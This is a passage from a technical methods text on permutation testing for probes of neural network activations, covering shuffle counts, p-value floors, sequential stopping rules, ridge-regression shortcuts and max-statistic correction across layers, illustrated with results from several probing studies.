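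In *One Mistake, Three Layers*, Rahimimovassagh, Brown and colleagues (2026) probe a model that predicts protein structures, using the 96th of 100 control scores as the threshold. The probes identify the parts of a protein that line a binding pocket. Each layer gets its own threshold because probes may fit noise more easily in some layers than in others. Rahimimovassagh and colleagues prefer an order statistic to an interpolated percentile so that the threshold is a score a control actually obtained. A stronger reason to avoid interpolation is that it can change the error rate.

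*Learning to Read Out* (2026) illustrates the problem. It trains probes for 35 categories of word meaning on the weights that the small language model Pythia-160M uses to turn its final activations into word predictions. Each category has 20 shuffled-label controls, and the paper notes that p ≤ 0.05 requires beating all 20. But it uses a threshold that it calls slightly less strict, the 95th percentile of the control scores, interpolated between the two highest. Under the usual interpolation rule, this threshold is only a twentieth of the way from the second-highest score to the highest. A probe that scores below one control will therefore usually still pass, and the false positive rate is about 9%. With 100 controls, the interpolated percentile is just above the 95th-lowest score, and the rate is close to 6%. These error rates are nearly the same as those of b/m.

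The conclusion is safe in this case because the probes' median accuracy exceeded the median threshold by 0.170 early in the model's training and by 0.272 at the end. The paper also set each category's threshold to the higher of two values, one from the shuffled labels and one from randomly chosen words of similar length and frequency.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, build an effect size from such a threshold. They measure how similar two networks' activations are and shuffle the inputs of one network to obtain the controls. They include the real score when sorting, which doesn't change the decisions but makes the threshold the 96th of 101 values for 100 controls. They then rescale the similarity so that scores up to the threshold become 0 and a perfect score stays 1.

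This works better than a margin over the maximum because the threshold stabilizes as m grows, but it still mixes effect size with measurement precision. With linear rescaling of this kind, an AUROC of 0.80 would become about 0.50 with 50 test examples per class and about 0.42 with 20. The adjustment may suit Gröger and colleagues, who need to compare networks of different widths, because chance similarity varies with width. But chance AUROC is 0.5 on any test set, so the adjustment would make probe scores harder to compare.

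### Six results from brain recordings

*A Negative-Control Protocol for Clinical EEG Foundation-Model Benchmarks* reports enough detail to apply both rules. It uses shuffled-label controls for two of its five networks, REVE and BIOT, with 100 shuffles for each of six analyses. The values of b in this table follow from the p-values.

| Task | Network | AUROC | Null mean | Null standard deviation | b | p |
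|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seizure or no seizure | REVE | 0.793 | 0.502 | 0.010 | 0 | 0.0099 |
| Alzheimer's or healthy | BIOT | 0.836 | 0.503 | 0.073 | 0 | 0.0099 |
| Alzheimer's or healthy | REVE | 0.860 | 0.507 | 0.114 | 0 | 0.0099 |
| Alzheimer's, frontotemporal dementia or healthy | REVE | 0.805 | 0.490 | 0.068 | 0 | 0.0099 |
| Alzheimer's or frontotemporal dementia | BIOT | 0.687 | 0.498 | 0.090 | 1 | 0.0198 |
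| Alzheimer's or frontotemporal dementia | REVE | 0.670 | 0.517 | 0.106 | 9 | 0.0990 |

In BIOT's analysis of the two dementias, one control in 100 matched or beat the real score of 0.687. The result passes at the 0.05 level but fails the maximum rule. If the researcher had run only 20 of those shuffles, the probe would have had an 80% chance of beating every control. REVE's 0.670 fails both rules, because nine controls did at least as well.

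These results don't show that BIOT's activations carry more information than REVE's about which dementia a person has. The two AUROCs differ by 0.017, less than a fifth of either null standard deviation. They also come from different analyses, since BIOT's probe classified four-second stretches of recording and REVE's classified one average vector per person. REVE's probe reached 0.767 on four-second stretches, but the study includes no shuffles for that version. According to the study, its shuffles do not compare the networks.

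The first four rows all have the lowest p-value that 100 shuffles allow, but their scores are not equally far from chance. REVE scores 3.1 standard deviations above the null mean for Alzheimer's against healthy people, and 29 for seizures. The p-value is the same because it depends only on b. This is a drawback of a test that makes no assumption about the shape of the null distribution, so the null mean and standard deviation are worth reporting too.

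The figure of 29 standard deviations is probably too high. For the seizure task, the study shuffled the labels of 9,712 four-second stretches within each of 23 patients. Neighbouring stretches from the same seizure probably resemble each other and share a label, so this shuffle is likely to make the control scores vary too little. The result is still hardly in doubt, because even a null standard deviation five times as large would leave the real score almost six standard deviations above chance.

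### What to report

A reader needs seven numbers to judge a probe against its controls: the observed AUROC, the mean, standard deviation and maximum of the control scores, the number of controls (m), the number of controls that reached the observed score (b) and the p-value (p). The reader also needs to know the kind of shuffle and the number of test examples in each class. A report with invented numbers might read: "The probe had an AUROC of 0.65 on 50 positive and 50 negative prompts. Over 200 free shuffles with retraining, control AUROCs had a mean of 0.499, a standard deviation of 0.059 and a maximum of 0.664. One control reached the observed score (p = 2/201 = 0.010)."

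The control maximum is the least important of these numbers, but it is easy to include and is informative once the reader knows m. A maximum of 0.90 among 200 controls with a standard deviation of 0.06 would suggest that something went wrong in at least one run.

Some recent papers outside language-model research come close to this standard. *Where Causal Discovery Breaks on Real Data* (2026), which uses quarterly company data, reports an AUROC of 0.658 against a null mean of 0.501 (standard deviation 0.033) and lists the excess of 0.157 separately. None of its 400 shuffles reached the observed score, and it describes the resulting p-value of 0.0025 as being at its floor. This wording is helpful because it makes clear that the number of shuffles set the p-value, and that more shuffles could have produced a lower one.

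*Characterizing Scanpath Decoding Pipelines with Perturbation Profiles* (2026), a study of eye movements, stores the mean and standard deviation of 1,000 shuffles with each result, along with the probability of a score as low as the observed one. The lower tail is worth checking for probes too, because an AUROC far below its controls gives an upper-tail p-value near 1, which looks like an ordinary null result. It may instead mean that the probe learned a cue whose relationship to the label is reversed in the test data, or that someone swapped the two classes.

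A researcher can also give a confidence interval for p∞. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) uses the Clopper–Pearson method, a standard way to calculate an interval for a proportion. If none of 99 shuffles reaches the real score, p is 0.01 and the 95% interval for p∞ runs from 0 to about 0.037. According to the paper, the interval describes only the uncertainty from running a limited number of shuffles, and it does not replace the p-value or measure effect size.

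## How many permutations are needed

Too few label shuffles can make significance impossible to reach, make the p-value depend heavily on the random seed, or cause a good probe to fail the test by chance. Avoiding the first problem takes far fewer shuffles than avoiding the other two.

### The lowest p-value available

With m controls, the p-value can't be lower than 1/(m + 1), so a test at the 0.05 level needs at least 19 controls and a test at the 0.01 level needs at least 99.

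A stricter significance level requires more permutations. *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (Yen, 2026) studied a language model that splits biographies into single claims and sometimes replaces a deliberately altered year with the true one. Yen tested whether probes trained on other conflicts between a text and a model's memory could detect these replacements, and compared the probe at each of 21 layers with 100 shuffled-label probes. With 100 shuffles, the lowest possible p-value is about 0.01. After correction for testing 21 layers, the best layer needed a p-value of at most 0.05/21, or about 0.0024, which takes at least 419 shuffles. No layer could have passed, however high its score, and Yen rightly calls this comparison uninformative.

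### How much the p-value varies between runs

Two researchers who shuffle the same labels with different random seeds will get different p-values. If p∞ is the share of controls that would reach the real score in an unlimited run, the share among m controls has a standard deviation of

√(p∞(1 − p∞)/m)

If the p-value from unlimited permutations would be 0.05, the standard error of the estimated p-value is 0.022 with 100 random-label controls and 0.007 with 1,000. Two researchers running the same test with 100 controls each could easily report p-values of 0.03 and 0.09.

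Halving this error takes four times as many shuffles. *Permutation inference methods for multivariate meta-analysis* (2018) used 2,400 shuffles to keep the standard deviation at 0.0044 for a p-value of 0.05. It tested numbers from 100 to 4,000 and found that the error had little effect on its results from about 2,000 onwards. Its data allowed only 4,096 arrangements, so using all of them would have removed the error for less than twice the work. Most probe datasets allow far too many arrangements for that.

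### The chance of missing a real effect

Suppose a probe has an AUROC of 0.62 on 50 positive and 50 negative examples. The null standard deviation is 0.058, so about 2% of shuffles will score at least as high, and the probe would pass at the 0.05 level with unlimited shuffles. With 19 controls, it has to score higher than all of them, which has a probability of 0.98¹⁹, or 68%. With 99 controls, it passes if no more than four reach its score, which happens 95% of the time. With 999 controls, up to 49 may reach its score, and it will almost certainly pass.

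The same binomial calculation gives the chance of passing for other values of p∞:

| p∞ | 19 controls | 99 controls | 999 controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 83% | 99.7% | almost 100% |
| 0.02 | 68% | 95% | almost 100% |
| 0.04 | 46% | 64% | 93% |
| 0.06 | 31% | 28% | 8% |

A probe in the last row should fail, but with 19 controls it passes 32% of the time. This is its resampling risk, the term Fischer and Ramdas (2024) use in *Sequential Monte-Carlo testing by betting* for the chance that a limited number of shuffles gives a different verdict from an unlimited number. The overall false positive rate is still exactly 5% in each column. Using few controls instead causes real effects to go undetected and makes verdicts depend on luck.

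Adding controls can also make a probe less likely to pass. Cha, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *More Permutations Do Not Always Increase Power* that the number of controls allowed to reach the real score rises only in steps. At the 0.05 level, a probe has to beat every control whether there are 19 or 38, so the chance of passing in the example falls from 68% with 19 controls to 46% with 38. With a 39th control, one control may reach the real score, and the chance rises to 82%.

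Power peaks when (m + 1)α is a whole number, which is a reason to choose 99 or 999 controls rather than 100 or 1,000. The gain is tiny at these sizes, and using 100 controls instead of 99 lowers the example probe's power by 0.2 percentage points. According to Cha and colleagues, earlier work also favoured such values. Hope (1968) and Jöckel (1986) showed, under different assumptions, that power rises steadily from one such value of m to the next, while Marriott (1979) was concerned with the stability of the result.

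Cha and colleagues also recommend fixing the number of controls, m, in advance. Suppose a researcher runs 19 controls and, if the probe fails, adds another 20 and recalculates the p-value. A useless probe then passes 6.2% of the time instead of 5%, and adding more controls after further failures would raise the rate again.

### Stopping early

A researcher can still stop early without extra false positives if the test accounts for it. Besag and Clifford proposed the best-known method in 1991. The researcher chooses a number h and a maximum m, then runs controls one at a time until h of them have reached the real score or all m are done. If the hth such control is the nth one run, the p-value is h/n. If fewer than h controls reach the real score, the p-value is the usual (b + 1)/(m + 1), where b is the number that did.

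The case h = 1 shows why h/n doesn't need 1 added to its numerator and denominator. If control n is the first to reach the real score, the real probe has outscored the previous n − 1 controls, and a useless probe does that with probability 1/n.

With m = 99 and h = 5, this procedure gives the same results at the 0.05 level as running all 99 controls, because a probe fails once five controls reach its score. For a useless probe that half the controls match, testing typically stops after about ten controls. A good probe still requires all 99, so the method saves the most time when a researcher tests many layers and expects to find nothing in most of them.

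The rule also allows stopping early when the result is significant. If h = 10 and none of the first 190 controls reaches the real score, the p-value can't exceed 0.05, since even ten matches in a row would give 10/200. *Multiple testing with anytime-valid Monte Carlo p-values* (2024) uses this reasoning to stop after 190 + ℓ controls, where ℓ is the number that have reached the real score. The same reasoning applied to the ordinary p-value would require at least 950 controls.

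Fischer and Ramdas give a method that lets the researcher stop at any time, even for an unplanned reason. The researcher starts with an imaginary dollar and, before each control, bets on whether that control's score will reach the real score. If L of the first t − 1 controls have done so, the next one will do so with probability (L + 1)/(t + 1) under the null hypothesis, and the bets pay fair odds based on this probability. In a fair game, the chance of ever turning $1 into $20 is at most 1 in 20, so a researcher testing at the 0.05 level can stop and declare the probe significant once the dollar has grown to $20.

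The most aggressive strategy stakes everything on the next control falling short. Its wealth reaches 20 after 19 wins in a row and drops to zero at the first loss, so it is the same test as beating 19 controls, with the same resampling risk. A more patient strategy bets as though p∞ had some fixed value q. After T controls, ℓ of which have reached the real score, its wealth is

(T + 1) × C(T, ℓ) × q^ℓ (1 − q)^(T − ℓ)

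For the 0.05 level, Fischer and Ramdas derive q = 1/55. A probe that beats every control then passes after 44 controls, and a probe with p∞ below 1/55 is certain to pass eventually. Mixing several values of q extends this guarantee to any p∞ below a limit that the researcher can set arbitrarily close to 0.05. They also suggest giving up when the wealth falls below 0.05, because it is then very unlikely to recover if the null hypothesis is true. In their simulations, the betting strategies could stop sooner than Besag and Clifford's method without losing power.

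### Fitting a curve to the control scores

Another way to use fewer shuffles is to fit a curve to the control scores and read the p-value from it. The simplest choice is a normal distribution with the controls' mean and standard deviation. The brain-recording results in *A Negative-Control Protocol for Clinical EEG Foundation-Model Benchmarks* allow a rough check of this method. For the comparison of the two dementias, the normal curve gives p-values of 0.018 for BIOT and 0.074 for REVE, while counting controls gave 0.020 and 0.099. For REVE's comparison of Alzheimer's patients with healthy people, the curve gives about 0.001, a tenth of the lowest value that 100 shuffles allow.

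The last figure depends most on the assumption of normality, and we can't check it against the controls because none of them scored that high. Pahikkala and colleagues showed that cross-validated AUROCs can be far from normally distributed.

Tail fitting makes a weaker assumption. It uses only the highest controls, such as the top 100 of 1,000, and fits a generalized Pareto distribution to the amounts by which they exceed a threshold u. For a real score s above u,

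p ≈ (share of controls above u) × (1 + ξ(s − u)/σ)^(−1/ξ)

where the researcher estimates the shape ξ and the scale σ from those amounts. The justification comes from extreme-value theory: for most smooth distributions, the part above a high enough threshold has approximately this form. So u must be high, yet enough controls must lie above it to estimate two parameters, and the scores must not be lumpy, as AUROCs on a small test set are. If ξ is negative, which is quite likely for a score that can't exceed 1, the fitted curve ends at some maximum and gives any higher score a p-value of zero. Neither kind of curve has the exact error rate of a permutation test.

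### When a few controls are enough

A few controls will often reveal a serious fault. If the null standard deviation is 0.058, the average of five controls has a standard deviation of 0.026, so an average of 0.60 would be almost four standard deviations above chance. Detecting a leak that raised scores by only 0.02 would take about 35 controls, even with a threshold of two standard deviations.

A few controls can also be enough if the real score is far above them and the researcher is willing to assume that control scores are normally distributed. Student's t distribution accounts for the uncertainty in a standard deviation estimated from so few scores. To reach p = 0.001, the real score must be 26 control standard deviations above the control mean with three controls, 7.9 with five and 3.7 with 20.

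### What the shuffles cost

The number of probes to fit is the number of shuffles times the number of layers times the number of folds. With 1,000 shuffles, 32 layers and five-fold cross-validation, that is 160,000 fits, which take about four and a half hours at a tenth of a second each. Choosing among five weight penalties by an inner five-fold cross-validation multiplies the number of fits by 26. Shuffling the labels doesn't change the activations, so the language model has to run only once.

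A finished probe with a separate test set needs no refitting, so there is little reason to stop at 100 shuffles.

Braun (2026), in *Excess Separability*, avoids most of the refitting by using ridge regression instead of logistic regression. The study asks whether a model's activations reveal that it saw benchmark questions during training. Its probes try to separate suspect questions, labelled +1, from reference questions, labelled −1. Ridge regression chooses the weights that minimize the squared error plus a penalty λ on large weights, and the solution is

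w = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹Xᵀy

where each row of X is a training example's activation vector, y is the list of training labels and I is the identity matrix. The prediction for a held-out example x is xᵀw. Everything in it except y depends only on the activations and λ.

Suppose each example has one activation value, the training values are 1 and 2, the held-out value is 3, and λ = 1. The held-out prediction is 3(y₁ + 2y₂)/(1 + 4 + 1) = 0.5y₁ + y₂, where y₁ and y₂ are the training labels. With labels +1 and −1 it is −0.5, and with the labels swapped it is +0.5. The coefficients 0.5 and 1 don't depend on the labels, so permuting the labels doesn't require refitting the probe.

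Doing this for every held-out example gives a matrix Π, with zeros wherever two examples are in the same fold. The held-out predictions are Πy. To run a control, the researcher shuffles y and multiplies it by the same Π, which gives exactly the predictions a refitted probe would make.

Logistic regression has no such matrix because its predictions are not a fixed linear combination of the labels. The equation for its best weights contains those weights inside the nonlinear function 1/(1 + e^(−score)), so the computer has to search for new weights after every shuffle.

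With 1,000 questions in each set and 2,048 activation values per question, Braun needed 6.51 seconds to build the matrix and 1.19 milliseconds for each shuffle. Two thousand shuffles took 2.4 seconds, while refitting would have taken a projected 1.9 hours. Braun reports a speedup of about 2,919 times, but including the time to build the matrix reduces it to about 770 times.

The shortcut is exact only if Π doesn't depend on the labels. Folds balanced by class break this condition, and so does a penalty λ chosen for its performance on the real labels. Braun chooses λ on an inner split of the training data, so an exact refit would have to repeat that choice for each shuffle. Fixing λ in advance avoids this. The real probe must also use ridge regression, because a ridge null distribution doesn't necessarily apply to a logistic probe.

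### Uncertainty that more shuffles don't remove

The same study shows how a precise p-value can still be wrong. Two sets of questions may differ in wording or topic, and a probe may detect these differences more easily at some layers than at others. To correct for this, Braun splits the reference questions into two halves that differ on the surface, measures how well probes separate them at each layer, and subtracts this pattern from the main result. The shuffles don't account for error in this pattern, which is an estimate that depends on a random split.

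Braun repeated the estimate with eight random seeds in each of four tests on models deliberately trained on benchmark questions. The correction's standard deviation was 1.30 to 1.56 times that of the shuffled-label results. When Braun added random noise of the measured size to every shuffled result, the p-value of one of the four tests rose from 0.0075 to 0.0745.

The size of this change is plausible because the ratio in that test was 1.31, so the noise widened the null distribution by a factor of √(1 + 1.31²), or about 1.65. A million shuffles would only have measured the misleading 0.0075 more precisely. There was already reason to doubt the result, because it came from a model that had seen the questions seven times, while the tests on a model that had seen them 50 times found nothing significant.

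### What recent papers use

Recent papers differ widely in how many shuffles they run. Ke, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Neurons Reveal When LLMs Misuse Tools*, generally use 20, but only three where computing power was limited. They use the shuffled labels to rebuild the directions that steer a model's behaviour, rather than to retrain their detector. *Why2Speak* (2026), which probes models that decide whether to intervene, averages its shuffled-label controls over five random seeds. Zhao (2025), in *Probing Spectrum-Like Organization of States of Mind in Transformer Representation Spaces*, uses 200 shuffles to test whether activations reflect the state of mind that a sentence expresses, from despair to calm.

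| Study | Shuffles | Lowest possible p |
|---|---|---|
| Ke and colleagues, limited resources | 3 | 0.25 |
| *Why2Speak* | 5 | 0.17 |
| *Refit the Probe* | 10 | 0.091 |
| Ke and colleagues, usual number | 20 | 0.048 |
| *A Negative-Control Protocol for Clinical EEG Foundation-Model Benchmarks* | 100 | 0.0099 |
| Yen, shuffled-label probes | 100 | 0.0099 |
| Jalal-Kamali | 200 | 0.0050 |
| Zhao | 200 | 0.0050 |

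A high floor on the p-value matters only if the paper has to report one. The ten shuffles in *Refit the Probe* are enough to show that its controls stay at the level that position alone explains. Five shuffles can also be enough for this, but an average over five seeds hides their spread, which a reader needs to judge how far the real score stands out from the controls.

Ke and colleagues report a permutation p-value of 0.238 for steering with the neurons that their probe weighted most heavily. This equals 5/21, the value they would get if four of 20 shuffles did at least as well. The 95% interval for p∞ would then run from about 0.06 to 0.44, so the result does not support an effect, but it is too imprecise to conclude much more from it.

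All ten of Zhao's p-values are 0.00498, the lowest possible with 200 shuffles, although the probes' scores differ considerably. Each shuffle required a refit for every combination of 20 data splits, five sets of activations and two kinds of label, so the 200 shuffles took 40,000 refits. Half of these were ridge regressions on fixed splits. With a fixed penalty, Braun's shortcut would have made thousands of shuffles practical for that half.

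## When the best of many probes is reported

The calculations so far assume a single probe chosen in advance. Most researchers train a probe at every layer, often at several token positions and with several settings, and report the one that scores highest. If the real probe is the best of 32 layers, each control also has to be the best of the same 32 layers.

This brings in a second maximum, which is easy to confuse with the control maximum. Here are some invented AUROCs for four layers and three shuffles:

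| | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Best layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real labels | 0.52 | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.62 |
| Shuffle 1 | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Shuffle 2 | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.63 |
| Shuffle 3 | 0.49 | 0.44 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 0.51 |

Each entry in the last column is the highest score in the search grid for one set of labels. The control maximum is 0.63, the highest of the three control entries in that column, and the real probe's best score of 0.62 is below it. At layer 3, where the real probe did best, 0.62 beats all three controls (0.53, 0.60 and 0.46). But layer 3 was chosen using the real labels, and the same search on the second shuffle would have chosen layer 2, with a score of 0.63.

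If 32 useless probes, one per layer, had independent scores and each had a 5% chance of passing by luck, at least one would pass 81% of the time.

### The max-statistic

To account for the search, the researcher repeats all of it for every shuffle:

1. Run the whole search with the real labels and record the highest held-out score.
2. Shuffle the labels once, with whatever restriction the data require.
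3. Using these shuffled labels, train and score a probe at every point of the search grid. Keep only the highest score, which is the max-statistic for this shuffle.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are m max-statistics.
5. Count how many of them reach the real score and calculate the p-value as for a single probe.

In the invented example, one of three max-statistics reaches 0.62, so p is 2/4, or 0.5.

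The same shuffle of the labels must be used at every layer. Each layer of a language model adds an update to the previous layer's output, so neighbouring layers contain much of the same information, and a shuffle on which the layer 14 probe happens to score well will tend to give a high score at layer 15 too. Using a new shuffle at each layer would remove this correlation between scores and make the max-statistics too high.

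Suppose, as an extreme case, that all 32 layers are identical and the test set has 50 positives and 50 negatives, which makes the null standard deviation 0.058. Searching across layers then gains nothing, so if the control scores are normally distributed, the correct threshold at the 0.05 level is the single-layer value, 0.595. Shuffling the labels separately at each layer would produce 32 independent scores and raise the threshold to 0.671. For a real network, the correct threshold is somewhere between these values, and using the same shuffled labels at every layer gives it without estimating the correlation between layers.

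### One threshold for the whole grid

A family-wise error is at least one false positive in a set of tests. *Connectivity-based fixel enhancement*, a brain imaging paper, explains why to use the maximum score: a family-wise error happens if and only if that score exceeds the threshold. So if no layer carries information about the label, and the highest score exceeds the threshold in 5% of shuffles, the chance of a false positive at one or more layers is also 5%.

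The argument still works if some layers carry information and others don't. For any shuffle, the best score among the uninformative layers can't be higher than the best score over the whole grid, so a threshold based on the whole grid is at least as strict as one based on the uninformative layers alone. The argument does require the shuffles to reproduce the joint distribution of scores at the uninformative layers, a condition called subset pivotality. When it holds, the researcher can call every layer that scores above the threshold significant, not only the best one.

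Peter Westfall and Stanley Young set out the method in a 1993 book on resampling, and a 2002 primer by Thomas Nichols and Andrew Holmes helped make it standard in brain imaging. A brain scan can contain tens of thousands of small volumes, each with its own test, and neighbouring volumes are correlated, as neighbouring layers are. *Connectivity-based fixel enhancement* permutes complete images for the same reason that a probe study should reuse a shuffle across layers. *Multivoxel Pattern Analysis for fMRI Data*, a review of methods for classifying brain activity, gives essentially the recipe above: permute the labels, compute the maximum, repeat many times and read off the threshold.

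*Controlling the familywise error rate in widefield optical neuroimaging of functional connectivity* tested permutation on images of mouse brains and found that it controlled family-wise error as predicted, whereas a competing method based on random field theory did not. According to the paper, the comparison somewhat favoured permutation because the reference standard was itself a permutation test.

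A single threshold suits a grid whose cells have similar null distributions. If one cell used a test set with 20 examples per class and another used 500, their null standard deviations would be 0.092 and 0.018, and the small test set would make the threshold needlessly high for the large one. Converting each score to a p-value before taking the best avoids this but takes more shuffles. The conversion may make little difference for layers scored on the same examples. Rahimimovassagh and colleagues used separate thresholds for the 48 layers of their protein model, and these differed by only about 0.003 within each group of proteins.

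### The Bonferroni correction

The simplest alternative is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. As *Fast Random Permutation Tests Enable Objective Evaluation of Methods for Single-Subject fMRI* explains, each test needs a stricter level than the whole set. For 32 layers and a family-wise level of 0.05, each layer's p-value must be at most 0.05/32, or about 0.0016, which takes at least 639 shuffles per layer.

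The max-statistic needs only 19 shuffles in all, because there is only one test. Each of them still involves 32 probes, so the minimum is 608 probes compared with 20,448 for Bonferroni. (For the sake of power, 99 or more is still a better choice.)

Bonferroni also ignores the correlation between layers. In the example with 50 positives and 50 negatives, it always sets the threshold at about 0.671, which is nearly exact if the layers are independent but far too strict if they are identical.

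Yen's 100 shuffles were too few to reach significance after Bonferroni correction for 21 layers, but they would have been enough to test the best layer. Jalal-Kamali's p-value of 1/201 for each of the later layers becomes 0.0995 when multiplied by the 20 layers tested, which is not significant at the 0.05 level, however far the probes scored above their controls. If Jalal-Kamali used the same 200 shuffles for all 20 layers, the scores already computed are enough for the max-statistic.

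### Scanning the layers for truth

In *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, Vicidomini (2026) looked for a direction in the activations of Qwen2.5-1.5B that separates true statements from false ones. The main dataset has 45 pairs such as "The Sun is a star" and "The Sun is a planet". At each of 29 layers, Vicidomini subtracted the false statement's activations from the true one's and took the direction that dominates these differences. Vicidomini used labels only to decide which end of the direction counts as true and to score the result on held-out pairs.

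For each of 200 controls, Vicidomini randomly swapped "true" and "false" within the pairs, repeated the scan of all 29 layers and recorded the best AUROC. These maxima averaged 0.588, and their 95th percentile was 0.664. With the real labels, the best AUROC was 0.938, and no control came near that, so p = 1/201. This p-value needs no further correction for the choice of layer, because each control also used the best of the 29 layers.

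Comparing a weaker result with 0.5 would have been misleading. Freely shuffling the labels of 45 positives and 45 negatives gives AUROCs with a standard deviation of 0.061, so an AUROC of 0.62 would be about two standard deviations above chance. That would pass at the 0.05 level for a single layer chosen in advance, but it would be unremarkable as the best of 29 layers.

The threshold of 0.664 also applies only to this dataset and method. On a harder mixture of 250 pairs, the best AUROC was only 0.638, but again no control reached it, because chance scores vary less on a larger test set. An ordinary logistic probe reached 0.989 on the 45 pairs, but the p-value is for the single direction, so the logistic probe would need its own controls.

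### Three shuffles of a large grid

Chiu and Liu (2026) repeated the search with far fewer shuffles in *Probing Functional Correctness in Diffusion Language Models*, an ACL student workshop paper. Diffusion language models start from masked text and fill it in over many steps. Chiu and Liu trained probes on two models to predict whether the finished output would be correct in four tasks: structured data, school mathematics, programming and science questions. They divided the output into four regions and trained one probe per region at each layer, giving 132 probes per step for one model and 116 for the other.

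Chiu and Liu's controls use three label shuffles and take the highest AUROC over the same grid of layers and regions. Across the eight combinations of model and task, the controls score 0.53 to 0.58, while the real probes score 0.65 to 0.88. Chiu and Liu correctly attribute the controls' margin over 0.5 to selection.

With three shuffles, the p-value for any one combination can't be lower than 0.25. The eight results together provide stronger evidence. The two models answered the same questions, so their results may not be independent, but the four tasks use different questions. If no activations carried information about correctness, the chance that the real labels would score higher than all three shuffles on all four tasks is at most (1/4)⁴, or about 0.004. (This assumes that no single shuffle reached the real score, which we can't confirm if the values from 0.53 to 0.58 are averages over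 the three.) So there is good evidence of a signal in at least one task, and the sizes of the gaps suggest one in most of them, but the shuffles alone can't establish it for any particular task.

The paper also compares seven steps of the filling-in process. A claim about the best step would need controls that search over steps as well.

### An average compared with a maximum

*Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* reports real scores for the best layer, chosen separately for each model and writing style, but its control average of 0.488 covers all layers. The best-layer control scores average 0.557 and appear only in an appendix.

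The difference matters most for clinical notes, the writing style on which the probes did worst:

| Model | Best layer, real labels | Best layer, shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.608 | 0.546 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.614 | 0.561 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.623 | 0.592 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.681 | 0.612 |

All four real scores look comfortably above chance when compared with 0.488, but they exceed their own controls by only 0.03 to 0.07, and the null standard deviation for a single layer on a test set of this size is about 0.04. The comparison with the controls is rough because the controls in the appendix may have been scored on a different set of examples. The paper doesn't report how many shuffles produced each value, so readers can't calculate a p-value. On textbook prose, the probes score 0.733 to 0.802, compared with 0.509 to 0.562 for the shuffled labels, so selection is unlikely to explain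 those results.

### Searching over positions and pipelines

Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Unread or Unenforced?*, tested whether the activations of a content guard, a model that screens prompts for harmful requests, still show that a request is harmful after someone has disguised its text. They trained one probe on plain prompts at each combination of 32 layers and two token positions, then tested all 64 probes on disguised versions of the prompts. For each of 200 controls, they shuffled the labels of the test prompts and took the best AUROC over the 64 probes.

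They keep the trained probes fixed, which is appropriate because the question is whether these probes rank the disguised prompts better than chance. They justify this by saying that a probe trained on shuffled labels gives nearly constant scores, so its AUROC falls to 0.5. That reason is less convincing, because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. With fixed probes, they could also have run many thousands of shuffles with little computation.

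Harmful prompts were longer on average, and length alone separated the classes with an AUROC of 0.654. Zhang and colleagues therefore shuffled labels only among prompts of similar length. On one guard, 17 of 19 disguises passed the permutation test with unrestricted shuffling, but only 6 passed with length-matched shuffling. On the other guard, the number fell from 12 to 7.

The max-statistic corrects for choosing the best of 64 probes, but not for testing 19 disguises. At the 0.05 level, about one disguise per guard would pass by chance even if none left anything to detect. A Bonferroni correction for 19 tests would require at least 379 shuffles. Since every disguise uses the same 200 prompts, one could also apply each shuffle to all 19 disguises and take the highest of the 19 × 64 = 1,216 scores.

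A search can also cover whole analysis pipelines. In a simulation with 40 people and no real effect, Alve picked the best of several pipelines and compared two controls. On each shuffle, one control reran only the winning pipeline, while the other repeated the whole search.

| | 1 pipeline | 4 pipelines | 8 pipelines |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positives, winner only | 6.7% | 10.0% | 24.0% |
| False positives, search repeated | 6.7% | 3.3% | 4.0% |
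| 95th percentile of controls, winner only | 0.677 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| 95th percentile of controls, search repeated | 0.677 | 0.715 | 0.719 |

With eight pipelines, leaving out the search made the threshold about 0.05 too low and produced nearly five times as many false positives as intended. The simulation used only 25 simulated datasets, so the 24% represents 6 datasets, with a 95% interval from about 9 to 45%, and the 4% represents one. This is enough to show that the first method is wrong, but the support for the second is mainly mathematical.

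Alve also ran both kinds of control on wrist-activity recordings from 55 people, 23 of whom had depression. Over 23 shuffles, repeating the search raised the mean control AUROC from 0.502 to 0.564. The real AUROC of 0.928 was above all the controls, so the p-value was 1/24, or 0.042, with or without repeating the search. That is the smallest p-value possible with 23 shuffles, and only just below 0.05, so the test can't show whether the search affected the strength of the evidence.

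The average of 0.564 is puzzling because Alve chose the pipelines using only the training folds, which should leave held-out scores near 0.5. Alve suggests that pooling scores from different kinds of model may explain it. Whatever the cause, the comparison is still fair because the real score went through the same procedure.

### Trying every possible relabelling

Rahimi Noshanagh and Dehghani Amirabad (2026), in *Do Knowledge- and Reasoning-Oriented Benchmarks Induce Stable Representation Signatures in LLMs?*, tested whether five language models represent questions that call for knowledge differently from questions that call for reasoning. They used 16 school and university subjects, eight of each kind, with 100 questions per subject. All questions in a subject share the same label, so there are only 12,870 ways to assign eight subjects to each group, and they tried every one.

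For every assignment, they searched three kinds of activation in every layer for the largest difference between the two groups' averages, relative to the spread within the groups. This largest difference was significant at their chosen level of 0.01 in three of the five models. In the other two, p was 0.0145 and 0.072. These p-values are exact for the 16 subjects, so a clearer answer would take more subjects, not more shuffles.

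They then trained a probe at the selected place, holding out some subjects for testing, and repeated this step too for every assignment. The probes' scores (0.78 to 0.81 macro-F1) are somewhat inflated because they chose the place using all 16 subjects, including the test subjects. Every other assignment had the same advantage, so this does not bias the p-values, which were at most 0.0042.

A significant maximum shows that there is a difference somewhere in the network, but it is much weaker evidence of where the difference is. In the study, only two of the five models had their maximum in the same place on a second set of subjects, and none had it in the same place across all three sets compared.

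### Finding where a signal begins

To find the first layer at which a probe works, researchers can report the first layer whose score exceeds the max-statistic threshold. This keeps the chance of even one false positive across all layers to 5%, but a weak signal may not cross so high a threshold until well after the layer where it begins.

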